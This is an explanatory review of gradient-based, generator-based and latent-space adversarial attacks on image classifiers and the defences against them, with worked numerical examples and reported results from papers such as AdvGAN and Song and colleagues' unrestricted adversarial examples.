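# Generative and latent-space methods for adversarial attacks and defences

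## What is a generated adversarial attack?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give the wrong label where a person would still give the right one. In image classification, it is usually an ordinary picture plus a perturbation, a change to the pixel values that people tend not to notice. Most attack methods compute the perturbation separately for each picture by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. A generated attack instead uses a generative model, a neural network that produces images or image-like data. The model either outputs the perturbation directly or produces a range of realistic images, which the attacker searches for one that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers use such attacks to test classifiers and to train more robust ones.

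### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its true label and L(f(x), y) the loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on y. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, write the attacker's problem in its usual form:

x_adv = arg max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

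The attacker looks for the image with the highest loss among all images within distance ε of x. The most common measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images store each value as a level from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range 0 to 1, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most eight levels. Researchers use the budget in place of human judgement, assuming that so small a change would not alter the label a person gives the picture.

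Solving this exactly for a deep network is out of reach, but a crude approximation works surprisingly well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. A perturbation of size ε that matches the sign of every weight shifts the output by εmn. Each separate change stays tiny while the total grows with the number of inputs. Applied to a network, the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

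x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation delivers all of them in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Here is a single FGSM step on an invented grey image of four pixels, with ε = 8/255:

| Pixel | Original level | Gradient | Sign | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
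| 1 | 120 | 0.90 | + | 128 |
| 2 | 64 | −0.20 | − | 56 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.05 | + | 208 |
| 4 | 31 | −1.40 | − | 23 |

Pixel 3 moves the full eight levels even though its gradient is close to zero, because the budget caps each pixel separately and moving one pixel less would not let another move more. Under a linear approximation, the loss rises by 8/255 × (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 1.40) = 0.08, which would rarely change a classifier's answer. But an image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values. With the same average gradient magnitude, the predicted rise would be 768 times larger, about 61, which is far too large for the linear approximation to hold. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions to the loss cancel on average.

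The gradient at x describes the loss only near x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)) )

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With steps of three levels, pixel 1 would go from 120 to 123, 126 and then 129, which the projection would reduce to 128. If the gradient at pixel 3 turned negative after the first step, PGD would bring that pixel back down, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step.

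*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) examined how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different places with almost the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find points with much higher loss, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture has shaped the field, and if it holds, a generator will find it hard to improve on PGD.

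### What the attacker can see

Everything so far assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker has at most the classifier's outputs. Some black-box attacks use the scores for each class, and others use only the final label. Transfer attacks need no access to the classifier. The attacker builds adversarial examples on their own surrogate model, then tries them on the classifier.

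An attack that succeeds more often on the network used to craft it can succeed less often on another network. Wang and colleagues ran FGSM and a ten-step version of it on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, was 49.2% for the single step and 99.6% for ten steps. When they passed the same images to a different network, VGG-16, the single step did better, with 54.6% against 36.5% for ten steps. A plausible explanation is that the longer search exploits quirks of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 lacks. The review counts generator-based methods as one of six classes of transfer attack, so a generator's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was measured on.

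### Training against attacks

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same magnitude left it at 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered, and mere exposure to altered images did not help. Mądry and colleagues put the idea into a general form, with θ for the classifier's weights and δ for the perturbation:

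min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack problem. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on attacked images instead of clean ones. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the trained network had a robust accuracy of 46%, meaning it still classified 46% of test images correctly under attack. A much tougher test three years later reduced the released model's figure only to 44%.

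Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation because K attack steps require K extra gradient computations per image in every epoch. Much of the interest in generated attacks comes from the hope of replacing these steps with a single pass through a network.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A defence can also score well because it spoils the attacker's gradients while the adversarial examples remain where they were. This is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They distinguished three causes, each with its own remedy:

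- Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image first. The attacker runs the filter as normal on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, substitutes a smooth approximation, often simply the identity.
- Randomised defences give a different gradient on every run. The attacker averages over many runs.
- Very deep or looping computations make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the image as x = h(z), for a well-behaved function h, and searches over z.

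Some unexpected attack results are signs of gradient masking. A single-step attack may beat an iterative one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, even though the iterative and white-box attacks should do at least as well. An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget may also fail on some images, even though it should always succeed because it can replace the whole image.

Researchers kept testing their own defences with attacks that were too weak, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. The first maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero on a very confident classifier. To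 avoid this, the second targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a ratio of differences between class scores that stays the same if a defence multiplies all its scores by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

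One CIFAR-10 defence in the AutoAttack tests shows why the mixture of attacks matters. It classified 79.28% of clean images correctly, and the original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. FAB found no adversarial examples, but the two PGD variants reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it outperformed all three gradient-based attacks, which is the sign of gradient masking described above. Across 49 models, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13.

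Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence can still do well on it without being robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that adds noise to its input at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.9%. Accuracy fell to 13.8% when they computed the attack with a plain average in place of the classifier's rule for combining predictions, averaged gradients over the noise and ran more steps. They tested only 100 images, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. An earlier version of the evaluation overstated the damage because a bug let perturbations grow to ten times the budget, so claims about attacks need checking as much as claims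 about defences.

### Generative models

This literature uses a few kinds of generative model. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN has a generator G, which turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. Training adjusts D to distinguish real images from generated ones, and adjusts G to make D misclassify generated images as real. "Adversarial" refers here to the contest between the two networks, which is often confused with the unrelated use of the word in "adversarial examples".

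Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks an extra input y, such as a class label. The objective of the conditional GAN is

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x | y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | y)))]

The first term is higher when D accepts real images, the second when D rejects generated ones, and G is trained to lower the second. In their MNIST experiment, z was a list of 100 random numbers and y a digit from 0 to 9, and G turned the two into the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The vector z is the latent code, which *Bidirectional Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes as the intrinsic factors of the image, as opposed to the outside information in the condition. If y fixes the digit as a 7, z determines features such as slant and stroke thickness. In practice, a generator may give nearly the same output whatever z is, a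 failure called mode collapse. The condition can also be a whole image, which is the setup relevant to perturbing a given picture.

An autoencoder combines two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the difference between input and output, which forces the code to keep what is typical of the data and drop the rest. Training a diffusion model involves adding graded amounts of noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, so it usually needs many passes where a GAN needs one.

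### Two ways to generate an attack

In the first approach, the attacker trains a network G(x, z) to output a perturbation for an image x, given a latent code z. The attacker then adds the perturbation to x and keeps the sum within the budget. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early example, AdvGAN. Its generator takes only x, without a latent code, so it gives one perturbation per image and target class. The network in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) instead outputs the mean and spread of a distribution of perturbations for each image, and the user can draw as many as they want.

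The second way starts from a finished image generator G(z, y) and searches for a latent code whose image the classifier gets wrong:

z* = arg max over z of L(f(G(z, y)), y)

This kind of attack produces a whole synthetic image, so there is no original picture to measure its distance from. The image's label comes from the condition given to the generator, which should draw a 7 when the condition is 7. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) uses the common term for attacks without a distance bound, unrestricted adversarial examples. They can cause errors that no eight-level perturbation could, but their labels are less certain. If the search drifts to a code whose image looks like a 1, a classifier that answers "1" is correct. A small ε nearly always preserves the original label, but without that bound a person has to check the image.

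The mathematics resembles the change of variable x = h(z) that Athalye and colleagues used against defences with exploding gradients. In both cases the attacker searches a space of codes, and a function turns each code into an image.

### Amortisation

What separates a trained perturbation network from PGD is when the computation happens. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the general pattern. Suppose a user must solve the same kind of optimisation problem again and again, each time for a different context x. Instead of solving each from scratch, the user trains a model to predict the solution from x. The word comes from accounting, where it means spreading out a cost. For attacks, x is the image and the solution is the perturbation. PGD searches for the best δ for each image separately. A generator with weights φ goes through one long optimisation,

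max over φ of E[ L(f(x + G_φ(x)), y) ],

after which each new attack takes a forward pass. If training costs as much as T runs of PGD and a forward pass costs next to nothing, the generator pays for itself after about T images.

Amos calls a model fully amortised if it no longer uses the objective after training, and semi-amortised if it still does, typically in an iterative loop. AdvGAN is fully amortised, so its perturbation network can produce each attack with little computation. Its creators call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the classifier to train the network but not afterwards. The latent search is closer to semi-amortised. Its image generator needs training only once and can be used against any number of classifiers, but each attack requires a separate search that uses the classifier.

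Generators save compute at the expense of attack quality, and part of this trade-off follows from the formula. Even the best possible generator can only match the true maximum of the loss for each image, so it can beat PGD only where PGD stops short of that maximum. A real generator will usually do worse than the ideal one, since it uses the same weights for every image and has no second step to correct a bad guess. Amos observes that full amortisation tends to work best when solutions have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 dimensions, but one for a 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for larger classifiers, has 150,528.

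Even a very modest form of amortisation trades success rate for speed. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps FGSM but replaces its backward pass with a trained linear predictor, which estimates the gradient from values already computed in the forward pass. This produces more than six times as many successful attacks per second, but a smaller share of attacks succeed. That may be worthwhile for producing training data in bulk, but not for measuring robustness, because every attack that fails for lack of precision makes the classifier look safer than it is.

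## How does a network learn to produce perturbations for any given image?

A perturbation generator trains against a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The generator changes a batch of images, the classifier labels the results, and backpropagation carries the error back through the classifier to the generator's weights. FGSM uses the same kind of pixel gradient to change one image, while generator training uses it to slightly adjust weights that affect every later image. Generator designs differ mainly in how they define the error.

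### Adversarial transformation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, introduced the idea. Their network g takes an image x and outputs an altered version that the classifier f should assign to a chosen class t. Training minimises

β · ‖g(x) − x‖₂ + ‖f(g(x)) − r(f(x), t)‖₂

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one. The second compares the classifier's output on the new image with a desired output, which the function r computes from the classifier's output on the original image. r raises the probability of class t to α times the current highest probability, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a 3 the probabilities 0.70 for 3, 0.20 for 8 and 0.10 for 7. If the target is 7 and α is 1.5, the value used in the experiments, r changes 0.10 to 1.05 and divides all three values by their new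 total, 1.95. The desired output is then 0.54 for 7, 0.36 for 3 and 0.10 for 8.

The generator only has to make the classifier rank 7 above 3 while keeping the other classes in order. Requiring a probability of 1 for 7 would mean removing all evidence of a 3, which takes a larger change to the image. Training needs no labels because the reranking function r uses the classifier's outputs.

The weight β sets the trade-off between fidelity and success. On MNIST, lowering it from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one architecture's average success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. Each target digit also needed its own network.

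The attacks depended heavily on the classifier used in training. One set made that classifier output the target class on 82.5% of images, but the rate on four other classifiers was only 7.7% to 28.9%. One of those four differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights, yet the rate there was 15.7%. When Baluja and Fischer trained a generator against three classifiers at once, the rates on the two classifiers left out of training rose from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

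### Building the budget into the network

The loss above discourages large changes without ruling them out. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, moved the limit into the network itself. Their generator, GAP, outputs a perturbation G(x) and multiplies it by

min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖)

before adding it to the image. If the budget is eight levels and the largest change is 16, every change halves. PGD's projection would instead cut the 16 to 8 and leave a change of 4 alone. Scaling preserves the pattern of the perturbation, but it wastes part of the budget unless the changes are about equally large everywhere. With an ℓ∞ limit, GAP's perturbations did in fact spread out to use most of the allowance at each pixel.

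With the limit in place, one loss term is enough. For an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong answer, the loss is −log H, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. If the loss is computed separately for each image, the logarithm means that raising H further on an already misclassified image has little effect on the loss, so training concentrates on images the classifier still gets right. For a targeted attack, the loss is log H, with the target class replacing the true label.

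Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a universal version, whose generator receives a fixed random pattern instead of an image and so produces a single perturbation for all images. Giving the generator the image helped in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. With a budget of ten levels, the image-dependent attack reached its target class on 89.1% of images on average, and the universal attack on 52.0%. But in untargeted attacks on VGG-16, the universal perturbation changed 83.7% of predictions and the image-dependent ones only 80.8%. The image-dependent generator could have matched the universal one by producing the same perturbation for every image, so the shortfall must come from training. Poursaeed and colleagues noted that the image-dependent generator had converged to simple patterns that work on most images. *NAG* (2017) showed that a generator can also take random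 codes and learn a different perturbation for each.

### AdvGAN's three loss terms

AdvGAN, from Xiao and colleagues, adds a discriminator D, trained as in an ordinary GAN to distinguish original images from attacked ones. Its loss has three parts:

L_adv = E[ ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t) ]

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ]

The total is L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge. The generator minimises it, while the discriminator maximises L_GAN.

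L_adv rewards perturbations that fool the target model. In the experiments, ℓ was the highest score of any other class minus the score of class t, with a floor of zero, so this term is zero once t has the highest score. Without L_adv, training would not produce an attack, since a perturbation of zero leaves the image looking real and has no size, and so would do very well on the other two terms.

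L_GAN rewards attacked images that the discriminator accepts as real. When Xiao and colleagues removed L_GAN on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 91.1%.

L_hinge penalises a perturbation only when its size exceeds the threshold c. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the discriminator and also replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on ‖G(x)‖₂, much as Baluja and Fischer had done, success fell further, to 86.2%, probably because a plain penalty keeps shrinking perturbations that are already small enough. They did not report removing L_hinge alone. Only the discriminator would then restrain the perturbation, and it might not penalise a large change that looked natural, such as a thicker pen stroke.

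The discriminator loss is meant to improve appearance, so it is odd that it also raises the success rate. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their examples succeed because they lie closer to real images, but their experiment does not test this explanation. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator loss. They were working on universal perturbations, which cannot adapt to the image they must blend into, so the two findings may not conflict. Still, the evidence for using a discriminator is thin.

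A study with human judges does not settle the matter either. Fifty people saw pairs of original and attacked images and picked the attacked one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the perturbation budget was only 0.01, or about two and a half levels out of 255. Few people would notice a change that small, whatever loss produced it, and the study had no comparison group without a discriminator.

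### One training step

Suppose the target class is 3 and a batch of 128 digits includes a 7. The numbers below are invented.

1. The generator produces a perturbation for each image, and the program adds it to the image.
2. The discriminator receives the original and the attacked images. Its weights change so that D(x) rises and D(x + G(x)) falls.
3. The attacked images go to both the classifier and the updated discriminator. For the 7, the classifier's score is 9 for class 7 and 4 for class 3, so L_adv is 5. The discriminator gives a probability of 0.2 that the image is real, so the generator's part of L_GAN is log 0.8, or −0.22. The perturbation has norm 3.5 against a threshold of 3, so L_hinge is 0.5. With α and β both equal to 1, the total is 5.28.
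4. Backpropagation runs through the classifier and the discriminator into the generator, and only the generator's weights change.

L_adv dominates at first. Once class 3 leads on this image, L_adv drops to zero, and the other losses for the image only push the generator towards a smaller and more natural-looking change. In practice, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms in L_GAN with squared errors to make training more stable. *AdvGAN++* (2019) updates the discriminator and generator in the same order but gives the generator random noise and the classifier's internal features for the image instead of the image itself.

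### Attacking a classifier without its gradients

The fourth step needs a classifier that the attacker can backpropagate through. For a black-box classifier b, Xiao and colleagues train a surrogate f to reproduce b's outputs, a technique called distillation. In the static version, the attacker collects b's outputs on a set of ordinary images, fits f to them, and then trains AdvGAN against f. Even if f matches b on all of those images, the two may differ on attacked images, which f was not trained on. The generator can then fool f by exploiting errors that b does not make.

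The dynamic version trains the surrogate and the generator in alternation. After each generator update, the attacker sends the new attacked images to b and refits the surrogate by minimising

E[ H(f(x), b(x)) + H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x))) ]

Here H is the cross-entropy between the two networks' outputs. The second term corrects the surrogate on the images the generator now produces. If the generator has found a weakness peculiar to the surrogate, b's answers expose it, and the next refit tends to remove it. Xiao and colleagues compared the two versions on five classifiers:

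| Black-box classifier | Success rate, static | Success rate, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static version already did well on model C because the surrogate had the same architecture. On model A and both CIFAR-10 networks, most of the attack's strength came from the repeated queries. The dynamic version is therefore a poor fit for an attacker who has no access to the classifier, or for use against a service that limits queries or watches for unusual ones.

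### AdvGAN on the MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public contest. In *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a digit classifier and released its code and architecture but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted the 10,000 test images with each pixel value changed by at most 0.3.

The leaderboard lists the defended network's robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. AdvGAN took first place among the black-box entries with 92.76%, meaning that the network still classified 9,276 of the attacked images correctly and got 724 wrong, about 7%. It may have got some of those 724 wrong even without an attack. The AdvGAN paper's abstract reports first place "with 92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread as the attack's success rate.

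The runner-up, PGD run against three separately trained copies of the network, reduced accuracy to 93.54%, so AdvGAN won by fooling the network on 78 more images. Entrants could not query the secret network freely while building an attack. They emailed in a finished set of images and received the predictions afterwards, so the contest tested transfer rather than the alternating scheme described above.

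AdvGAN's other score, 88.93%, is the accuracy of a robust network under attack in the semi-white-box setting. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator directly against this network, whose weights were public. They reported an accuracy of 93.66% under PGD, so AdvGAN lowered it by 4.7 percentage points more.

That lead may be partly due to a weak version of PGD. After the contest closed, Madry and colleagues released the secret network and tested white-box attacks on it. One run of PGD with 100 steps left 92.52% accuracy, but 50 runs from random starting points, counting a success in any run, left 89.62%. The best white-box attack they list, submitted in 2021, left 88.00%. AdvGAN's 88.93% was measured on a different network, so the comparison is indirect. But both networks had the same kind of training, and restarts alone lowered accuracy by almost three points. AdvGAN looks competitive with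 a thorough PGD attack here, but not clearly better.

### One network for many targets

AdvGAN's target class is fixed during training, so an attacker who wants to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 1,000 generators. *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a single network that takes the target class as a second input. During training, each image gets a random target, and the loss combines the cross-entropy towards that target with a penalty on the perturbed image's distance from the original.

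An encoder first turns the image into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where some visual pattern occurs. Han and colleagues tried two ways of adding the target:

- **Concatenation.** The network represents the target as a list of zeros with a single one at the chosen class. It repeats the list at every position of the grid, attaches it to the feature maps as extra channels, and mixes the two with a convolution.
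- **Recalibration.** A small network converts the target into one weight between 0 and 1 for each feature map, then multiplies the map by that weight. Choosing another target strengthens some patterns and weakens others.

A decoder then turns the result into the attacked image. Han and colleagues calculate that covering all of ImageNet with single-target generators such as GAP would take 120 million training iterations and 7,840 million parameters. Their network used 280,000 iterations and about 9 or 11 million parameters, depending on the design.

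The network lost little attack strength on the classifier used in training, making it predict the requested class for more than 98% of ImageNet images. The limit on the perturbation was fairly loose, allowing a root-mean-square average change of ten levels per pixel value with no separate cap on any one pixel.

Training one network for several target classes may also help its attacks transfer to other models. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues trained a single-target and a multi-target network against the same ResNet for the same number of iterations. When the attacks were transferred to VGG-16, the single-target network succeeded on 58.7% of images and the multi-target one on 67.7%. They suspect that competition between targets forces the network to learn more general patterns. Transfer was still poor on ImageNet, where attacks built on VGG-16 or on a ResNet reached the requested class on only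 1% to 8% of images when the victim came from the other family. Han and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, since an attack must push both networks to the same one of 999 wrong classes.

*GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same network for untargeted attacks, in which the attacker has no particular target class. For these attacks, the label input is a list of zeros, and training aims for the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. This replaces the usual untargeted objective, which is awkward to train alongside the targeted one because it raises a loss while the targeted one lowers a loss.

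Mao and colleagues report that the shared network did as well as separate ones, but their targeted results are hard to interpret. On MNIST with a budget of 0.2, the success rates are 11.6% to 13.3% for GAP++ and 11.5% to 12.5% for GAP networks trained on one target each. With ten classes, rates this low are weak evidence about the strength of either method, and the definition of the rate is unclear. The results support little beyond the claim that a shared network performs about as well as separate ones. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks transfer poorly.

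### Attacking features instead of labels

Transfer is weak in all of these results, and the loss may be part of the cause. When the loss is computed on the classifier's output, the generator only has to make the surrogate score a wrong class highest. It can do this by exploiting quirks of the surrogate's final layers that the victim may not share.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, argue for attacking a network's internal features rather than its label. A label reduces a picture to one category. The features that a well-trained network computes before it outputs the label are also useful for other tasks, such as detecting objects or judging whether two images are alike. Such widely useful features probably occur in some form in the victim network too, so destroying them should harm both networks.

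Generators moved in this direction in stages. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), or CDTP, still uses the surrogate's output, but its loss compares the output on the attacked image with the output on the clean one. The generator therefore has to move the output far from the original answer, not merely make it wrong. The paper reports that generators trained this way on paintings or cartoons could attack classifiers of natural photographs. LTP (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) brought the surrogate's mid-level features into the loss. BIA also attacks intermediate features, and aims to fool classifiers for other kinds of image when the attacker has only ImageNet data.

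The attack by Wu and colleagues, dSVA, uses no labels. Its surrogates are two vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and update a vector for each patch layer by layer. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from every patch's vector. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much of the second patch's value enters the first patch's update.

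Both surrogates learned from images without class labels. DINO learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture, which favours overall shape. MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, which favours texture. With x′ for the attacked image, the generator minimises

λ · cos( S_D ⊙ F_D(x), S_D ⊙ F_D(x′) ) + (1 − λ) · cos( S_M ⊙ F_M(x), S_M ⊙ F_M(x′) )

F_D(x) contains the keys from the second-to-last layer of DINO, and F_M(x) contains the queries from the same layer of MAE. The weights S_D and S_M measure how much attention each network gives to each patch of the clean image, and ⊙ multiplies each patch's features by its weight. Patches that cover the main object therefore count for more than background. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights the two networks equally.

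The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the clean features were (3, 4) and the attacked ones (4, −3), the cosine would be (12 − 12)/25 = 0, although both have length 5. Minimising the cosine turns the features away from their original direction. The formula doesn't include a class, so a wrong label is a by-product, and the attacker cannot choose which one.

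Wu and colleagues found that transfer tended to improve with layer depth but fell at the final layer, probably because that layer is specialised for the surrogate's own training task. Keys and queries worked better than a layer's full output, especially for MAE. With the same loss, a vision transformer trained on class labels gave weaker attacks than either DINO or MAE.

When Wu and colleagues compared generators on twelve victim classifiers, whether attacking features beat attacking outputs depended on the surrogate. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the feature-based BIA fooled 11 of the 12 victims on more images than the output-based CDTP did. With DenseNet-169 it did better on only two, and with a label-trained vision transformer on none. The full dSVA, trained against both DINO and MAE, beat the transformer-trained CDTP on ten victims. With only one surrogate, however, dSVA beat CDTP on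 just one victim using DINO and two using MAE. Much of dSVA's advantage therefore seems to come from training against two networks at once, which had already helped Baluja and Fischer's generators in 2017.

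## How are attacks found in the latent space of an image generator?

The other way to generate an attack is to search the latent space of a trained image generator for a code that produces an image the classifier gets wrong. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) developed the standard form of this attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They imagine an attacker who makes a new stop sign with a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an existing one. Drivers would still recognise the new sign, but it need not be a close copy of any existing sign.

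Let o(x) be the label that people give an image x. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that looks realistic to people and for which

f(x) ≠ o(x)

The definition also covers ordinary adversarial examples. Its weakness is that no program can compute o, so the search uses the requested class instead.

### Searching for a code

The generator comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN, a conditional GAN trained together with an extra classifier c that learns to label both real and generated images. After training, all the networks stay fixed and only the code z changes. Suppose people should see class s and the target classifier f should answer t. The search minimises

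L = −log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

Here g(z, s) is the generated image, z⁰ is a random starting code, and m is the number of entries in the code. This ε limits changes to the code, not to the pixels.

The first term falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong class. The last term rises if c stops recognising the intended class, which should happen when the image starts to look like a t. Song and colleagues hypothesise that c and f make largely unrelated mistakes, so an image that fools f will probably not fool c. Without the middle term, searches from different starting codes might all end at the same image.

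The search runs as follows:

1. Draw a random code z⁰ and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate the image, compute L and backpropagate through the classifiers and the generator to z.
3. Move z a small step against the gradient, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, between 100 and 500 in the experiments.
4. If f now answers t, keep the image. Otherwise start again from a new z⁰.

An example with invented numbers shows how strict the auxiliary check can be. Suppose a change to the latent code raises f's probability for the wrong class from 0.02 to 0.70, which lowers the first term by 3.6. If the same change lowers c's probability for the intended class from 0.98 to 0.90, the last term rises by 0.085 before weighting. With λ₂ = 100, the value used for photographs of house numbers and faces, this adds 8.5 to the total loss, so the loss rises overall.

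But λ₂ was zero in every MNIST attack, so the auxiliary classifier helped train the generator but was not used in the search. Only the requested class and the penalty for moving away from z⁰ kept the image looking like the intended digit.

A second version of the attack also optimises a small amount of noise added to the generated image, with a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

### Success against defended classifiers

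The search discards its failures, so every image it returns fools the classifier, but people may not see the intended class in it. To check this, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label. The workers could also press a button if an image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time. The reported success rate is the share of returned images for which the majority chose the class requested from the generator.

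Song and colleagues first attacked two certified defences on MNIST. Each comes with a proof that perturbations within a given budget can succeed on at most a certain share of images. For a budget of 0.1, these limits were 35.0% and 5.8%. The latent search had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. These results do not disprove the certificates, which cover only images within the budget.

They then attacked three adversarially trained networks:

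| Classifier | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network from Mądry and colleagues | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (faces, by gender), ResNet | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figures show that the networks resist small perturbations, but they are a poor basis for judging the other columns. PGD had a pixel budget and could target any wrong class, whereas the latent search had no such budget and had to reach a chosen class.

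The errors the attack found were mostly specific to the network it targeted. When Song and colleagues showed an ordinary ResNet the MNIST images with confirmed labels, it classified 92.7% correctly. With the added noise, accuracy fell to 73.8%. The noise limit was 0.3, the same as the total perturbation allowed in the MNIST challenge, so much of the transfer may have come from an ordinary perturbation added to a generated digit.

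### Searching near an existing image

The search can also start from a real picture. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN without class labels, along with an inverter I that maps an image back to a code. The inverter learns to make G(I(x)) resemble x, and to recover a random code z from the image G(z). The attack then looks for

z* = arg min over z of ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

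The attack starts from I(x), the latent code of the original image x, and looks for the nearest code whose image changes the classifier's answer. The attacker draws 5,000 random codes within a small radius of I(x), generates their images and queries the classifier. If no answer changes, the attacker widens the radius by 0.01 and tries again. A version that starts with a wide radius and narrows it runs about four times as fast. Neither version needs gradients, so the attack works on random forests (sets of decision trees that vote on the answer) and on systems that process sentences.

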